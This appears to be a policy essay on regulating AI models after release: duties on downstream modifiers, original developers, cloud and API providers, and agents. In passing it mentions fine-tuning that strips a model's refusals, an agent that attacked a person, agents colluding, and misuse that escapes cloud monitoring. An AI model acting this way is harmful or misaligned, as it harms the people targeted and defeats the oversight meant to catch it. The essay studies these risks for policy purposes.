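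Small companies are a bigger problem. The bookkeeping firm would fall far below a limit of $1 billion a year, and so would most people who download an open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for those models. Strict controls on owning them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

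*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI more broadly, covering both models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. But the definition stops covering a system as it ages and falls further behind, just as more people can afford to run it.

Goemans and colleagues add that licensing companies could protect established ones from competition, and that internal safety procedures can turn into box-ticking. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Ball now works at OpenAI. But Ball's paper predates that job, and its spending threshold would almost certainly put duties on OpenAI.

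Leicht accepts that rules on inputs will fail to prevent some scams and other crimes, because he sees no way to prevent them all without blocking the technology. His position is coherent, but the pensioners in the bookkeeping example would be among the victims.

### Regulating downstream developers

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with people who modify someone else's model. Lawmakers could put duties on them directly, require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, or add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability for carelessness.

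Direct duties let a regulator act against a dangerous modification instead of waiting for the original developer to do so. But they could drive small firms out of the market, and many modifiers would lack the skill, or enough information about the original model, to find the risks. Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate only those whose changes raise risk to an unacceptable level, and only if a duty on them would meaningfully reduce it. They consider many ways to pick out this group, including these:

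| Criterion | Why it is attractive | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the downstream developer | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| Compute used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
| Changes to safety features | A fairly good sign of some risks | Misses new abilities that leave the safeguards alone |
| Fine-tuning on weapons-related data | Targets a dangerous kind of training | Misses scaffolds, and the line between sensitive and ordinary biology is unclear |
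| Gain in capability | Probably close to the actual risk | Nobody can measure it until after the change |
| Rise in the cost of running the model | May reveal heavier reasoning | Applies only to some kinds of change |

No criterion in the table is good enough alone, so they propose a test that combines several:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
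2. Did the modifier knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk?

Reasons under the last question could include a warning from the original developer, a marked gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute. A modifier who answers yes to the first question and to either of the others would have to register with the authorities and show that the change does not create an unacceptable risk, or that they have dealt with the risk.

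This would improve on the Commission's one-third criterion in an important case. Someone who spends $80 fine-tuning a regulated model to remove its refusals would have duties, because the second question does not depend on compute.

The test would still miss the bookkeeping firm, which left the safeguards alone, used very little compute and had no reason to suspect that its software could impersonate people. If the law regulated only models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the first question would also exclude everything built on Kimi K2.5, including Cloudflare's security agent. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could become unacceptably dangerous after modification, but they want to start with a narrow rule.

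The third question also gives modifiers a reason not to test their products, since a test might give them grounds for concern. Requiring the original developer to identify dangerous modifications and publish warnings about them could partly solve this, because a company that made one of them after a warning could hardly claim that it had no reason to worry.

The law could also require the original developer to vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for training on weapons-related data, leave a larger safety margin, or block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, such as 10% of the compute used in the original training. Many of these measures are impractical for models with published weights. For closed models, they might lead developers to forbid modifications altogether or store customers' conversations for longer. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the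 fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do.

Liability can deal with risks that lawmakers did not foresee, and it imposes costs only when harm occurs. But victims usually know far less than developers about how a model works, so they may struggle to prove carelessness. Guidance is quicker and lets governments try out rules before making them compulsory. It may also help courts decide what reasonable care means, but anyone who modifies a model can ignore it.

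Williams and colleagues recommend that governments at least issue guidance, and that any government regulating original developers also require them to address modifications. Governments would then regulate downstream developers directly if modified models still caused enough harm. This order makes sense for harms that leave evidence and can be compensated. It is riskier for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence could be a disaster. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, and suggest this may be partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

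### What aircraft and explosives have in common with models

In aviation, an aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate to show that its design is safe. Another company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets needs a supplemental type certificate and has to test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft. Small changes face lighter checks, while a fundamental redesign may require a new type certificate.

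Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat modified models similarly. The comparison works particularly well for scaffolds. A web browser and a language model may each be fairly harmless alone, so it makes sense to test them together.

The law could give the original supplier of an AI model duties like those of chemical sellers. EU sellers of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives must check that each buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. EU food businesses must know who supplied a product to them and whom they supplied it to. A similar record for AI would have shown at once which model Cursor used to build Composer 2.

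Both industries deal in physical goods, though. A large aircraft is hard to modify in secret, and buying another tonne of ammonium nitrate means going back to a seller, whereas a model can be copied from a friend. Perhaps the closest equivalent to a chemical seller is the site that hosts the model's weights. *Responsibility follows control* notes that such a site controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs and which access restrictions it enforces. These measures could help honest users know what they are downloading, but they cannot affect existing copies.

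### Systems, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues propose several further places to intervene, and are unusually open about the drawbacks.

Under system governance, a company whose product makes a model significantly more capable would take some responsibility for testing it and adding safeguards. Coding, cybersecurity and AI research are the obvious areas to start with. Most products add little to the model they use, so giving all their makers the same duties would be pointless. Goemans and colleagues admit that finding the few that add a lot is challenging.

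Agent governance covers what an agent may do and how others can identify it. It could include limits on access, a unique ID for each agent and standard ways for agents to communicate. Scott Shambaugh could have used an ID linked to an operator to find out who was running the agent that attacked him. A criminal could omit the ID, but websites could turn away agents without one. Goemans and colleagues also want tests of groups of agents, since agents may collude or conflict in ways that tests of a single model can't show.

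Cloud governance would involve the companies that rent out computing power. Goemans and colleagues discuss three methods:

| Method | What the cloud company would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Verify who is renting the hardware | Critics say it conflicts with privacy rules |
| Content monitoring | Scan for signs of misuse, and keep logs only when the signs are strong | Customers who run their own models may need confidentiality, and monitoring at scale may not be legal or affordable |
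| Usage patterns | Look for unusual spikes in inference compute | Dangerous work may not stand out |

The methods look more promising together. A suspicious request during a spike in computing might justify looking at a few logs, unless the customer is a verified security company doing its normal work. But Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing, a spike too small for any cloud company to notice, and someone with a suitable computer at home doesn't need a cloud company.

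Stout would concentrate on APIs instead. The company that runs an API can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can, so it can often stop misuse most cheaply. His main example is distillation. In July 2026, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of using deceptive access to Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, better API security might have kept some of Fable's capabilities out of Kimi K3, which anyone can now download. Stout opposes restrictions on open weights because defenders also need cheap models, for example to detect phishing on billions of devices. This is a good argument for keeping open models available, but API monitoring cannot show how people use those models after downloading them.

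The last proposal, societal resilience, would make attacks less damaging whatever model the attacker uses. Goemans and colleagues cite the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. People who otherwise disagree support such measures. Howard wants to protect DNA printers and other sensitive equipment, Wang and colleagues want to preserve the physical barriers to biological weapons, and Ball and Ramakrishnan call for massive investment in protecting infrastructure if dangerous models spread.

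Defenders can make hospitals, banks and waterworks more resilient to attack without finding the model or the person who modified it, but they have to anticipate the type of attack. Protecting every one of these institutions would also be slow and expensive.

Critics could fairly say that adopting all these proposals would spread regulators too thin. Goemans and colleagues answer that governments don't have to do everything immediately, but that they would be unprepared if they waited for model rules to fail.

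### Which combinations would work?

The table applies the five conditions for catching a capability to three cases: a small firm's cheap fine-tuning of an open-weight model, a scaffold that thousands of people copy, and a downloaded model that someone runs privately to commit a crime. "Developer testing" means a legal duty on the original developer to test likely modifications and reassess the model after release.

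| Combination | Cheap fine-tuning | Widely copied scaffold | Downloaded model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rules and company rules | Misses a small firm outside the listed uses | Covers large developers and listed uses | Nobody is likely to find out in time |
| Use rules and developer testing | Works if the developer tried similar fine-tuning before release | Works on the developer's API if it reacts quickly | Depends on what the developer found before release |
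| Developer testing and duties on modifiers | Also covers firms that remove safeguards or have reason to suspect a danger | Also covers identifiable companies that build powerful products with it | Honest firms would register, but criminals would not |
| Developer testing and cloud monitoring | The training run is probably too small to notice | Might reveal heavy use on rented chips | Fails on the user's own computer |
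| Developer testing and resilience | Can limit harm from a type of attack that someone anticipated | The same | The same, even if nobody identifies the user |

The best combination for cheap fine-tuning is probably developer testing plus duties on modifiers. The original developer can look for latent abilities, and the modifier can check what its own data has added. If neither has reason to suspect a new ability, as with the bookkeeping firm, nobody looks for it and the combination fails. Adding a use rule would help only if the rule covered the firm's product and required checks for the kind of harm the new ability could cause.

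A copied scaffold is harder to regulate because so many people could be responsible. The author may have posted it for harmless research, and each user may have changed it slightly. If the model is available only through an API, the model's developer can test the scaffold and block dangerous uses for everyone. If the weights are open, duties on companies that sell powerful agents would not cover someone who copies the same code for private use.

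When a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, almost every duty that applies after release depends on the criminal's cooperation. Developer testing can still help, but only if a dangerous result leads the developer to change the model or withhold the weights. Company rules could make a large developer more likely to do so, though a government may have little power over one based abroad. After the weights are released, resilience is the only measure in the table that does not require the authorities to find the criminal first.
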